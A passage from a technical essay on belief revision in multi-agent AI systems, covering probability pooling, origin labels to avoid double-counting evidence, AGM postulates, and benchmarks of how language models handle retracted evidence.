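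This argument is of little help to someone building agents, because Operator can decode the number only if it knows the shared prior exactly and everything Reader might have seen. If Reader rounds to the nearest 10%, both formats produce "50%" and Operator can no longer decode it. A language model that reports "about even" is rounding in the same way.

Rounded numbers do much better when the agents' observations are substitutes, meaning roughly that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) proves that under a condition of this kind, agents who approximately agree are also close to the pooled answer. *False Consensus* shows that observations are substitutes if they are independent once the true answer is fixed. Reader's web page and Operator's trial call would meet this condition if their errors were independent.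 Starting from even odds, if the page takes Reader to 80% (4 to 1) and the call takes Operator to 90% (9 to 1), either agent can multiply the odds and get 36 to 1, or 97%. The two formats are the opposite case, since each is worthless without the other. An agent that holds half of such a pair should send the fact itself.

Averaging probabilities instead of multiplying odds creates a different problem, because the result can depend on whether the agents learned a piece of news before or after they averaged. Suppose one agent thinks P is 80% likely and that the move will certainly work if P is true. Another thinks P is 20% likely and that the move will certainly fail if P is true. Both then learn P. If they update first and then average, they give the move a 50% chance of working. If they average first, they give P 50% and "P, and the move works" 40%, so on learning P they give the move an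 80% chance. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus in Motion*, prove that the order makes no difference if all the agents gave the news the same probability beforehand. Otherwise, an agent that announces a probability should specify which news it already includes.

### Sound numbers that do not fit together

Probabilities from different agents can also contradict each other when no agent has made a mistake. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of a research component that puts a Republican win at 0.6 and a forecasting component that puts a Democratic win at 0.6. Each probability is valid by itself, but they sum to 1.2. Anyone who bought both bets at those prices would pay 1.2 and get back 1 whoever won.

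In another of Kotawala's examples, a planner asked four specialists about the largest IPO by a US AI startup in 2026. Each judged the probability that the company would be of one type: an infrastructure company, a model lab, an applications company, or anything else. No specialist knew that these were the only four possibilities, and their probabilities added up to 2.50 instead of 1.

To measure how often this happens, Kotawala took sets of linked questions and randomly assigned each question to one of four language models. Each model's own answers to a set had already been adjusted to be consistent, so any inconsistency came from mixing models. Across 1,876 combinations, the mixed answers broke the laws of probability in 94% of the sets where exactly one outcome had to occur, 66% of those pairing a claim with its negation, 43% of those involving "or" and 33% of those involving "and". Rerunning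 the exactly-one-outcome sets on a stronger panel, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reduced the average error by 39%, but 97.8% of the combinations were still inconsistent. Using one model for every question didn't remove the problem either, as four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 still produced 22–60% of the original error, depending on the type of question.

The obvious remedies helped only in part:

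- Giving the specialists web search results left the answers no better, or made them worse, in 20 of 30 sets.
- Telling specialists about the other outcomes and their colleagues' numbers cut the average error from 0.519 to 0.298 on 20 hard sets, but left some error in every one.
- Asking another language model to reconcile the answers reduced the error from 0.214 to 0.028, and made 7 of 100 sets worse.

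A calculation that moves the probabilities to the nearest consistent set did work. When the outcomes must add up to 1, this usually means subtracting the same amount from each, so 0.6 and 0.6 become 0.5 and 0.5. The calculation takes about a millisecond, but the program needs a list of the constraints. Kotawala supplied that list, while the language models had to infer the constraints from text. Free-form conversation between agents contains no such list, so an agent that announces a probability can help by naming the set of outcomes its question belongs to.

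The practical gain depends on how a bettor uses the numbers. On 1,252 resolved bets, the repair raised the typical payoff by about 18% for bettors who staked money in proportion to the raw numbers. For bettors whose staking rule already corrected the inconsistency, the gain was under 1%, and the margin of error included zero.

The planner should store the original estimates and repeat the repair whenever one of them changes. Suppose the forecasting component withdraws its 0.6 for the Democrat after the repair. The only remaining estimate is 0.6 for the Republican, which leaves 0.4 for the Democrat. A planner that kept only the repaired numbers would still have 0.5 for each.

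### Counting the same evidence twice

So far, each agent has had its own information, but in most groups information also travels by several routes. Suppose Reader's web page reports success, and such a report is four times as likely if P is true as if it is false. When Reader announces this evidence, Operator should move from even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%.

Reader has also told Planner, which moves to 80% and tells Operator. Operator now has two messages, each supporting P at 4 to 1. If it treats them as independent, it multiplies again and reaches 16 to 1, or 94%, although both messages come from the same web page. If Operator then announces its 94% to Planner, Planner multiplies its own odds by 16 and goes from 4 to 1 to 64 to 1, or 98%. The agents could go on like this until both were practically certain. This is a numerical version of the circular support in the previous section.

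Now Reader discovers the test server and withdraws its evidence. Operator recorded that Reader's message multiplied its odds by 4, so it correctly divides by 4, which lowers the odds from 16 to 1 to 4 to 1. This leaves Operator 80% confident with no evidence, because its odds still include the copy that came through Planner. The error grows with the number of routes the evidence takes. If two more agents had also passed it on, Operator's odds would have risen to 256 to 1 and fallen only to 64 to 1.

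Planner could remove the copy by sending its own correction, but this relies on every intermediary to notice, recalculate and report. Operator also can't tell from a bare "80%" which intermediaries got their number from Reader.

### Keeping track of where evidence came from

With origin labels, Operator stores a list of observations instead of a running total. Reader sends "W, factor 4", and Planner passes on the same message. The labels match, so Operator enters W once, which raises its belief from 50% to 80%. When Reader withdraws W, Operator deletes the entry and returns to 50%, regardless of which agents relayed W.

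The labels also let an agent ignore duplicate evidence without losing independent support. Suppose Planner has found documentation (C) that doubles its odds to 8 to 1. It sends both entries, "W, factor 4" and "C, factor 2". Operator already has W, so it adds only C and also reaches 8 to 1, or 89%. When W is withdrawn, Operator keeps C and its odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. If Planner had sent just its 89%, Operator would have multiplied 4 by 8 and reached 97%, then fallen only to 89% after the withdrawal.

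A conclusion should carry the labels of what it rests on. If Planner announces D with the label W attached, Operator can tell that withdrawing W affects D, even if it has never heard of P. If Operator later makes its own trial call, it records that D rests on W or on T, much as de Kleer's system does with assumptions. Malheiro and colleagues left the labels out of their messages to keep traffic low. This does reduce traffic, since a conclusion reached from hundreds of observations would carry hundreds of labels.

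Sending the observation along with the label also lets Operator replace Reader's judgement, the factor of 4, with its own. For example, Operator may know that pages of this kind often describe test servers and prefer a factor of 2. It couldn't make that adjustment if Reader sent only "80%".

Labels don't show every shared source. If Reader and Planner open the same misleading page and label their visits separately, Operator will count two independent observations, though both contain the same error. Identifying the page in the label as well as the visit helps, but two pages copied from one press release would still look independent. A language-model agent may also leave the label out when it paraphrases a message. A careless or dishonest agent could attach a false label, which is why some systems accept only evidence tokens that a program can check.

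### When nobody knows the origin

Engineers who combine measurements from robots and sensors have faced double counting for decades. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) also calls it "rumor propagation", where data an agent has sent comes back to it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that machines exchange what is new in each measurement instead of their full current estimates. This is close to sending "W, factor 4" in place of "80%". When that isn't enough, the textbook recommends covariance intersection. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (Leonardos and Daniilidis, 2016) credits this method to Julier and Uhlmann.

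The method works with variances, which measure how large an estimate's errors tend to be. If two estimates of the same quantity have variances v₁ and v₂ and independent errors, the variance v of the best combination satisfies

1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂

Covariance intersection replaces this with a weighted average, where the weight ω lies between 0 and 1:

1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) compares the independence formula with covariance intersection on two estimates that each have variance 1. The independence formula gives a combined variance of 0.5, which is too low if one estimate is a copy of the other. Covariance intersection gives 1, so the second estimate adds no precision. But covariance intersection never understates the error, no matter how the estimates are related, as long as neither estimate's own variance is too low.

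*State Estimation* (2026) describes the method's results as pessimistic, because the method treats all the data as fully correlated and cannot use any independent information in it. For a single quantity, the combined precision is a weighted average of the two precisions, so it never exceeds that of the better estimate alone. Ten independent thermometers with variance 1 would give a combined variance of 1 instead of 0.1. The method does improve precision when each estimate is stronger in a different direction. Suppose one robot locates an object with variance 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and another robot has the reverse. Equal weights give a variance of 1.6 in each direction. If the robots' errors were independent, the correct figure would be 0.8.

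Some of the loss is avoidable if the designer knows which parts of the data are independent, a case for which Funk and colleagues derive tighter bounds. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* advises comparing a system's actual errors with those it predicts, since a persistent mismatch suggests that it has overlooked a correlation. Operator could do the same by checking whether the claims it rates 94% likely are true about 94% of the time.

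Covariance intersection keeps repeated evidence from inflating the combined probability, but some of the evidence's effect remains after its source withdraws it. The equivalent for odds is a weighted average of their logarithms, which with equal weights combines two messages at 4 to 1 into a single 4 to 1. The table compares this rule with plain multiplication and origin labels in two situations, one where Planner only repeats Reader's evidence and one where Planner has equally strong evidence of its own. Each cell gives Operator's probability for P before and after Reader's withdrawal.

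| How Operator combines the messages | Planner repeats Reader | Planner has its own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the odds | 94%, then 80% | 94%, then 80% |
| Averages the log-odds | 80%, then 80% | 80%, then 80% |
| Uses origin labels | 80%, then 50% | 94%, then 80% |

Only the row for origin labels is right throughout. The messages contain the same numbers in both situations, so any rule that uses only those numbers gives the same figures in both columns and can't be right in both. A sensible compromise is to multiply the odds for labelled evidence and average the rest, though the unlabelled part may remain after the evidence is withdrawn.

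### Whether reasons bring a group together

*Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe, 2026) reports a simulation in which agents that exchanged reasons formed more separate camps than agents that exchanged only verdicts, though one might expect reasons to help them agree. A hundred agents discuss whether a city should build tram lines. Each has an opinion, a number from 0 to 1, and a set of logical beliefs, such as "if we build trams, taxes will rise". An agent listens only to neighbours whose views are close enough to its own. It moves its opinion towards their average, merges its beliefs with theirs, and sometimes swaps a neighbour it disagrees with for a randomly chosen agent.

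Kataoka and colleagues then counted echo chambers, defined as connected groups that keep at least half of their links inside the group, hold identical views and never drift apart while the group exists. In the last condition, agents also adjust their opinions and beliefs to fit each other.

| What agents exchange | Opinion echo chambers (share of agents in them) | Belief echo chambers (share of agents in them) |
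|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | 1.71 (97.2%) | not counted |
| Beliefs only | not counted | 1.91 (70.9%) |
| Both | 2.59 (85.7%) | 2.41 (67.0%) |
| Both, adjusted to fit each other | 1.97 (19.3%) | 2.85 (69.5%) |

The extra camps may come from how agents chose whom to listen to, rather than from the reasons themselves. In the opinions-only runs, agents ignored differences in belief when making that choice. In the runs with both, a neighbour had to pass a test on opinion and another on belief, so agents had more grounds for shutting each other out. The simulation also contains no facts about trams for agents to discover, so a well-founded belief has no advantage over a baseless one. It therefore measures only whether agents end up alike, not whether they are right.

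A correction conflicts with what the receiver believes, so a filter that accepts messages only from agents with similar views can block it. If Planner, one of the billing agents, used such a filter, it might ignore Reader just when Reader had withdrawn P, and a fuller message would give Planner more to disagree with.

### Naming what is taken back

The tram study is itself a corrected version. Kataoka and colleagues found an error in the code behind the figures in their original conference paper and published new figures in November 2026. In their notice, they identify the faulty calculation, say that all the reported echo-chamber figures were wrong, and specify which of the six tested hypotheses no longer holds, namely that fitting opinions to beliefs increases the number of opinion echo chambers. Readers can therefore still rely on the other five and know to replace any figures they quoted.

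Reader's withdrawal should be as specific. Suppose Operator has the web page W at 4 to 1 and its own trial call T at 9 to 1, so that it stands at 36 to 1, or 97%. Planner has also passed W on, with its label. Reader could phrase its message in three ways:

- "Disregard my earlier message." Operator discards the copy of W that came from Reader but has no instruction about the one from Planner, so it may stay at 97%.
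- "I withdraw P." Operator may delete P altogether and lose the trial call, which was sound.
- "I withdraw observation W." Operator removes W in every copy, keeps T, and stands at 9 to 1, or 90%.

Reader should also say that it is withdrawing W, not asserting that P is false, for the reason given at the start of the billing story. It should explain why it is withdrawing W so that other agents can check their own evidence for the same fault. If Planner's documentation C came from the same test site, Planner can withdraw C too, even though Reader has no information about C.

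Evidence sometimes turns out to be weaker than the sender thought, but not worthless. If the page did describe the live service but was a year old, Reader could send "W, factor 1.5 instead of 4". An agent with only W on its list would then move from 80% to 60%. If the message instead announced new evidence with a factor of 1.5, the receiver would keep the old entry as well, and its odds would rise to 6 to 1.

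Operator must also keep W on its list, marked as withdrawn, for as long as old copies might still arrive. If it deletes the entry and then receives a delayed message from Planner with "W, factor 4", it will add W again as a new entry, which undoes the correction.

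## How far a receiver should revise

Operator can use origin labels to find which entries to remove when Reader withdraws an observation. It still needs rules for what to do when a message contradicts something it believes on other grounds, and for how firmly to hold a new belief when the next message arrives. Logicians have studied these questions since the 1980s, at first for a single agent taking in a single claim.

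### The AGM postulates

AGM theory sets eight conditions, or postulates, on a rational revision. Four of them do most of the work. Suppose Planner hears not-P, that the service does not accept version 2:

- Success: Planner believes not-P afterwards.
- Consistency: Planner's new beliefs do not contradict each other, unless the new claim is itself a contradiction.
- Inclusion: Planner believes nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs together with not-P.
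- Vacuity: if Planner's old beliefs did not rule out not-P, it gives up none of them.

Of the other four postulates, one keeps the beliefs logically closed, one makes the wording of a claim irrelevant, and two extend Inclusion and Vacuity to conjunctions. Together, the last two mean that hearing "A and B" has the same effect as hearing A and then adding B, as long as B doesn't conflict with what the agent believes after hearing A.

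Aravanis (2023), in *Collective Belief Revision*, describes the guiding principle as economy of information: the agent takes in the new claim and changes its old beliefs as little as possible. (Aravanis also proves that when every member of a group revises in this way, the group's merged beliefs need not change in a matching way.)

The postulates enforce this economy only weakly. When the new claim contradicts the old beliefs, the two together entail every sentence, so Inclusion rules nothing out, and Vacuity doesn't apply. If Planner responded to not-P by dropping all its old beliefs and believing only not-P and its consequences, it would still satisfy all eight postulates.

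To do better, an agent needs to rank its beliefs by how reluctant it is to give them up, a ranking called entrenchment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that beliefs with little explanatory power should be given up first, so a law of nature usually outlasts a single observation. Such a ranking is a guess about where the error lies. Given p, "if p then q" and not-q, Planner would probably keep its general rule and doubt Reader's report. That guess would be mistaken if the billing software can only write version-1 requests, because then the rule is wrong.

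### Denying a claim and withdrawing it

By the Levi identity, revising by not-P means withdrawing P and then adding not-P. Adding not-P can matter a great deal, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps to show. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob holds the first and also believes that Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Both then learn that the party will not support it. Abe still expects her to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her not to.

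If they had learned only that the report about the party was unfounded, Abe would again keep his belief about Ms. Smith, but Bob would have no view on her vote. Planner is in Bob's position if it believes that the billing job can move if and only if the service accepts version 2. A denial of P then gives Planner a reason to believe not-D, while a withdrawal of P only leaves D open.

Abe and Bob start with the same logically closed set of beliefs but react differently because they differ in which beliefs are basic and which are derived. A set that contains only the basic beliefs is called a belief base. Justifications and origin labels serve a similar purpose for software agents.

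The distinction also helps with the most disputed postulate for withdrawal, Recovery, which requires an agent that withdraws a claim and later accepts it again to regain all its old beliefs. This seems right for someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket and then believes it again. But suppose you read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then find out that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had a child. Later, a reliable source tells you that she did. Recovery would require you to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, even though you got that from the novel.

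The cause is logical closure. A closed set that contains "she had a son" also contains "if she had a child, she had a son". Withdrawing "she had a child" doesn't require dropping this conditional, so it stays in the set, and adding "she had a child" again restores "she had a son". An agent with a belief base can avoid this by deleting the beliefs it took from the novel. Likewise, if Reader withdraws its web page and Planner later learns P from someone else, Planner should regain P but not the page's other claims. Those should return only if Reader reinstates the page.

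### When the world has changed

The revisions discussed so far correct an agent's mistaken beliefs about a world that has not changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon, in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), argued that a different operation is needed when the world changes, and that the AGM postulates do not fit it without drastic modification. They call this operation "update", but that word has another meaning below, so here it is called "recording a change".

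The two operations call for different repairs in the billing example. Suppose Reader announces that the service never accepted version 2. Then Planner and everyone who relied on P were wrong from the start. Operator also has to reconsider its successful trial call T, because the live service can't have accepted it. The call probably reached a test server. Any agent that reported sending payments through version 2 needs to check whether they arrived.

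If Reader instead announces that the service stopped accepting version 2 yesterday, T remains a true record of last week, and earlier payments remain valid. Conclusions about the present, such as D and S, must still be retracted, and someone should check the payments sent since yesterday. If Reader announces only that "the service does not accept version 2", the receiver has to guess which repair to make, so an announcement should include the date from which the claim holds.

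Belief update and belief revision can differ even when the new claim does not contradict what the receiver already believes. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, gives an example with two rooms, A and B. Each has a light that comes on when something moves in the room and stays on until someone switches it off by hand. An agent outside believes that the lights are either both on or both off.

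- A camera shows that the light in B is on, and the agent is certain that nobody has entered either room. The agent rules out "both off" and concludes that the light in A is on too.
- The agent sees a robot go into B, which would turn the light on if it was off. If both lights were on, both still are. If both were off, now only B's is on. The agent can't conclude anything about A.

When an agent learns more about an unchanged world, it selects among the states it considers possible. When it records a change, it works out what each of those states would have turned into. In the second case it therefore loses its belief that the lights match, even though "the light in B is on" was compatible with everything it believed. The vacuity postulate rules out this loss, so it can't hold for recording changes. Six of the eight AGM postulates do carry over.

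Bonanno also notes that an agent can repair contradictory beliefs by revising them, but not by recording a change. An agent that holds both P and not-P should therefore resolve the contradiction before it records that the service changed yesterday.

### How firmly to hold the correction

Baltag and Smets (2011), in *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth*, describe three responses to a message, depending on how much the receiver trusts its source. The receiver ranks the possibilities by plausibility and believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. A message changes the ranking:

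- Conservative upgrade is for a source the receiver barely trusts. It moves the most plausible possibilities that fit the message to the top and leaves the rest in order.
- Radical upgrade is for a source the receiver trusts strongly but considers fallible. It moves every possibility that fits the message above every one that doesn't, and keeps the order within each group.
- Update is for a source that cannot be wrong. It deletes every possibility that doesn't fit.

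In one example, a pollster called Charles wonders how Mary will vote. He thinks she will most likely vote Democrat, and that she is more likely not to vote than to vote Republican. In fact she will vote Republican. Charles hears that she will not vote Democrat, and later learns that she did vote.

| Response to "not Democrat" | Ranking afterwards | Charles then believes | On learning that she voted |
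|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative upgrade | no vote, Democrat, Republican | she won't vote | she voted Democrat |
| Radical upgrade | no vote, Republican, Democrat | she won't vote | she voted Republican |
| Update | no vote, Republican | she won't vote | she voted Republican |

(The published text has Charles reverting to "Republican" after the conservative upgrade. This is a slip, since that upgrade leaves Democrat above Republican.)

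All three responses give Charles the same belief after the first message. They differ after the second, which contradicts his belief that Mary won't vote. If he responded to the first with a conservative upgrade, he now goes back to the belief it corrected, although nobody has told him that the first message was wrong.

Planner could make the same mistake. Suppose it ranks three possibilities from most to least likely: the service accepts version 2 from all customers, from none, or only from those with new contracts. Reader says that the service doesn't accept it from all customers. Planner makes a conservative upgrade, and later hears that some version-2 requests have gone through. It then concludes again that the service accepts version 2 from all customers, and resumes the migration.

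Radical upgrade and update have different consequences when the first message was false. If Mary did vote Democrat and Charles finds out, a radical upgrade lets him believe it, because that possibility is still at the bottom of his ranking. An update would have removed it, leaving him with no possibility that fits. Since Reader has already been wrong once, other agents should not treat its messages as updates. A safer response does not guarantee that beliefs will settle, because repeated conservative upgrades can make them cycle forever, even when every message is true.

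None of the three is a withdrawal. To withdraw "Democrat", Charles would follow a rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and rank the most plausible alternative equally with it. Democrat and no vote would then tie for first, so he would believe only that Mary won't vote Republican. On learning that she voted, he would again believe that she voted Democrat. This makes sense if he has other reasons for ranking Democrat above Republican, but not if both that ranking and his original belief came from the same retracted poll. The ranking doesn't record the source of its order, so an agent that uses one still needs origin labels.

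### Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

AGM theory leaves out beliefs about beliefs, and Success becomes a problem when they are added. Suppose Reader tells Planner, "The service does not accept version 2, and you believe that it does." Both halves are true when Reader sends the message. Once Planner accepts the first half, the second becomes false, so under Success Planner would believe a falsehood. For this reason, van Benthem and Smets call Success the most controversial postulate in logics that include such claims. The upgrades in Baltag and Smets are more suitable because, after a true message, the receiver believes that the message was true before it arrived.

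Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, ask what should happen to everyone's beliefs when one agent revises. They represent the group as a network of possible worlds. From each world, each agent has arrows to the worlds it considers possible there, and it believes whatever holds in all of them. The worlds reached by following Planner's arrows and then Operator's determine what Planner believes Operator believes. Planning programs use a single network because they can predict the effect of a series of actions by transforming the network once per action.

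The standard way to process an announcement is to delete the worlds that contradict it. This works for agents that know things but not for agents with mistaken beliefs. If Planner believes P, all its arrows lead to worlds where P is true. An announcement of not-P deletes those worlds and leaves Planner with no arrows. By definition, an agent with no arrows believes everything, including both P and not-P.

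Thielscher and Son therefore generalise the AGM postulates. Suppose Planner comes to believe not-P. Their postulates have these consequences for factual beliefs, meaning beliefs about the world and not about other agents' beliefs:

- Planner believes not-P, and its beliefs are consistent.
- No bystander, such as Reader or Operator, gains a factual belief.
- If Planner did not believe P beforehand, no agent loses a factual belief.
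- Any agent whose beliefs were consistent before the revision still has consistent beliefs after it.

The last of these, "Consistency 2", has no counterpart in the single-agent theory. The postulates allow bystanders to change their beliefs about what Planner believes, but don't require it.

The third condition applies only when Planner did not believe P, but a correction is needed only when it did. The postulates therefore don't stop bystanders from losing beliefs during a correction. When a new belief conflicts with the old ones, full meet, the simplest revision method in the paper, removes every agent's beliefs except logical truths and then adds the new belief. Thielscher and Son prove that this method satisfies all the generalised AGM postulates. Under it, Operator would lose its trial call and everything else it knew because Planner changed its mind about P.

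Full meet also fails one of their postulates for successive revisions, which requires that when a new belief contradicts an earlier one, all agents' factual beliefs end up as if the earlier one had never been adopted. Suppose Planner has no view on P, then accepts P, and then accepts not-P. Because it accepted P first, the switch to not-P erases what everyone else believed, though nobody would have lost any beliefs if Planner had accepted not-P directly.

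Their other methods use event models, which describe how each agent sees an event. Planner revises its beliefs, but the other agents think nothing has happened, so their beliefs stay the same. The table compares the results when Planner corrects its belief in P.

| Method | Operator's factual beliefs | What Operator believes about Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Full meet | erased | Planner has no opinion on P |
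| Event models | unchanged | whatever it believed before, such as that Planner believes P |

Both methods can leave Operator wrong about Planner. With event models, this is the right result if Planner revised privately, because Operator had no way of knowing. But if Planner announced the change, Operator should believe that Planner believes not-P. Thielscher and Son leave announcements to future work, along with postulates for beliefs about beliefs.

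The two event-model methods differ in how Planner revises its own beliefs. In the first, if Planner is unsure about the new claim, it discards the possibilities that conflict with it. If Planner believes the opposite, it alters every possibility just enough to make the new claim true. The second method alters the possibilities in both cases. The paper states that the first method satisfies all the generalised AGM postulates and that the second also satisfies the postulates for successive revisions, but simple cases contradict both claims.

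The second method gives the wrong result in Bonanno's two-room example. When the camera shows that the light in B is on, the agent should discard the possibility "both off". The method instead treats the correction as if the world had changed and alters that possibility to "A off, B on". The agent therefore remains unsure about A, which violates Vacuity.

The first method handles the rooms correctly but can violate the postulates for conjunctions, because its result can depend on whether two facts arrive in one message or two. Suppose Planner wrongly believes that the service rejects version 2, and also believes that its account has either both an access key and a spending quota, or neither. If Reader tells it that the service accepts version 2, and then that the account has a key, Planner rules out "neither" and concludes that there is a quota. If Reader sends both facts in one message,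 the message contradicts Planner's beliefs, so Planner alters both possibilities to include a key and is left unsure about the quota.

### Whether a receiver may refuse

Success requires the receiver to believe whatever it hears. Van Benthem and Smets point out that the latest message can therefore override long experience to the contrary. If Operator has made 500 successful version-2 calls and then receives one careless message that the service has never accepted version 2, Success requires Operator to believe the message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent may reasonably find some claims so implausible that nothing could make it believe them.

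Logicians have defined several kinds of revision that let an agent reject all or part of a new claim. In screened revision, the agent protects a set of core beliefs and rejects any claim that contradicts them. In credibility-limited revision, it decides which claims are credible and ignores the rest. In semi-revision, it adds the new claim to its belief base and then restores consistency by giving up either the claim or some of the old beliefs, depending on which matter more. In selective revision, it can accept part of a claim. For example, Operator might hear that "the service rejects version 2 and has closed our account" and believe only that the service rejects version 2.

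Credibility-limited revision replaces Success with a weaker postulate, relative success, under which the agent either accepts the claim or keeps its prior beliefs. To prevent arbitrary refusals, *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) also lists the condition that an agent that accepts a claim must accept any more general one. If Operator would believe that the service rejects version-2 refunds, it can't refuse to believe that the service rejects some version-2 requests. The paper shows that no such method exists if agents may start with inconsistent beliefs, which an agent would keep whenever it refused a claim.

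Besides accepting or ignoring new information, a receiver can stop ruling it out without believing it. *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (2019) calls such information allowable, and distinguishes it from credible information, which an agent believes, and rejected information, which an agent ignores. A detective who hears new evidence against Ann might stop believing that she is innocent without concluding that she is guilty. This would often be the right response for Operator when another agent denies P without giving evidence.

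Reports that the world has changed raise a further difficulty, because the change may have been impossible from some starting points. Aravanis and Koutras (2026), in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, imagine a robot that has instructions to move a cup to a table and fill it. If the cup is broken, the robot can move it but not fill it. Suppose an agent that doesn't know whether the cup is intact hears that the robot has carried out the instruction. There are four ways to handle the possibility that the cup was broken:

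- Katsuno and Mendelzon's method accepts the whole report, so the agent may consider it possible that the robot filled a broken cup.
- A credibility-limited method drops the possibility, so the agent concludes that the cup was intact.
- A variant of that method rejects the report for this possibility, so the broken cup stays where it was.
- The new method accepts the part that could have happened, so the broken cup is on the table and empty.

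The second conclusion is correct if the report is reliable, since only an intact cup could have been filled. If the robot reports "done" after doing what it could, the fourth conclusion is better. The receiver therefore needs to know what the sender means by "done", which the logic does not specify.

Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, defends the postulates against real-life counterexamples. AGM theory describes rational revision, so on this view an agent that breaks the postulates is revising irrationally. This is a weak reply to the case for refusing, because it is hardly irrational to disbelieve an unreliable source. A better reply is that AGM theory assumes the new information is reliable. The receiver first decides whether to accept a claim, and Success applies only to claims it has accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy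 describes screened and credibility-limited revision as two-step procedures of this kind. On this reading, Success and refusal are compatible, but all the difficulty moves to the first step, which the postulates don't cover.

A receiver can also accept that it received a message without accepting what the message claims. Camargo notes that AGM theory cannot represent "it was informed that P", but software agents can easily store it. Suppose Operator's trial call has left it with odds of 9 to 1 for P, and another agent sends a denial that is four times as likely if P is false as if P is true. Operator's odds fall to 9 to 4, or 69%, so it still believes P. If a second, independent denial of the same strength arrives, the odds fall to 9 to 16, or 36%, and Operator stops believing P. An agent that rejected and forgot the first denial would probably reject the second for the same reason, and could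 keep rejecting denials however many arrived.

A receiver has fewer grounds for refusing a withdrawal than a denial. Operator can weigh a denial of P against its trial call and disagree. But its only evidence for observation W was Reader's report, so it has no reason to keep W once Reader withdraws it.

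## Testing how language-model agents revise

Anyone can check a truth maintenance system by reading its rules and its file of justifications. A language-model agent has no such file, so the only way to find out how it handles withdrawals is to send it some and watch what it does. The results are easy to misread, because an agent that revises a belief after a correction may have understood the correction, or it may revise its beliefs after almost any message.

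### Taking away one reason among several

The simplest test to copy comes from *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* A model picks one of three candidates. The rule is that a candidate with priority wins, and that if nobody has priority, the highest score wins. The model answers, reads a message that withdraws the priority, and answers the same question again, with the original evidence and its own first answer still in the conversation. Each item comes in two versions:

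| | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | A 7, B 9, C 5 | A 9, B 7, C 5 |
| Who has priority | B | B |
| Right answer at first | B | B |
| Message | withdraw "B has priority" | withdraw "B has priority" |
| Right answer afterwards | B | A |

The study ran this test on ten open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All of them got the first question right every time. After the withdrawal, their accuracy averaged 93.1% when the answer should have changed and 46.7% when it should have stayed the same. Guessing would give 33%.

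Giving up a conclusion that other evidence still supports is over-withdrawal, as when Operator cancels the shutdown despite its successful trial call.

A test needs both items where a withdrawal should change the answer and items where it shouldn't, because a crude rule can get every item of one kind right. Suppose a model rules out B whenever B loses its priority, then picks the best remaining option. It gets every item right where the answer should change and every item wrong where it should stay the same. A model that ignores withdrawals and repeats its earlier answer does the reverse. Both models score 50% on an even mix, so accuracy has to be reported separately for each kind of item.

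The averages also hide large differences between models. Qwen3-14B scored 100% when the answer should change and 17.1% when it should stay, close to what the crude rule would produce. Llama-3.1-8B handled both versions well, scoring 96.8% and 91.1%. Gemma-3-4B scored 55.8% and 61.7%, which looks more like general inaccuracy than over-withdrawal.

The study repeated the test on three tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. In two of them, FOLIO and ProofWriter, the model judges whether a statement follows from a set of premises, and when the answer should change, the right new answer is always "Unknown". On FOLIO the models were right 63.1% of the time before the withdrawal. Afterwards they were right 81.3% of the time when the answer should change and 30.9% when it should stay. Models are unlikely to reason better with less evidence, so many of them were probably answering "Unknown" after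 any withdrawal. This over-withdrawal did not appear on bAbI, where the model works out a person's location from reports of their movements. There the models were right 56.4% of the time when the answer should change and 64.5% when it should stay.

Letting the model write a brief reason before answering raised accuracy on the candidate task from 46.7% to 74.5% when the answer should stay the same, and hardly affected the other cases. Instructions helped less. Telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence, and to keep the old answer if it still had support, added 8.6 points on the candidate task but only 3.2 on average over the four tasks. General advice to answer carefully added 1.4 points.

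Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the task, had by far the largest effect. With 1,000 training examples, all five models reached at least 98.8% on the candidate task in cases where the answer should stay the same. But they gained only 2 to 6 points on average on the other three tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 16.4% to 5.6% on FOLIO. They may have learned the task's pattern rather than how to weigh the remaining evidence. A builder who fine-tunes agents on one kind of correction should test them on another.

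Asking a model whether it needs to look at the evidence again can't replace testing the model. On both logic tasks, the models reported less need to look again when the answer should stay the same, but they made more mistakes in those cases.

### When nobody announces the change

Sometimes no withdrawal ever arrives, and the agent has to notice for itself that a new fact has undone an old one. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a leg broken at basketball. The two remarks sit in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, most of it unrelated conversation. Chao and colleagues then probe the model in three ways, which makes 1,200 questions:

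- A direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A loaded request, such as a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". To pass, the model has to reject the premise.
- An open task, such as a commute plan for this week. To pass, the model has to plan around the injury without a reminder.

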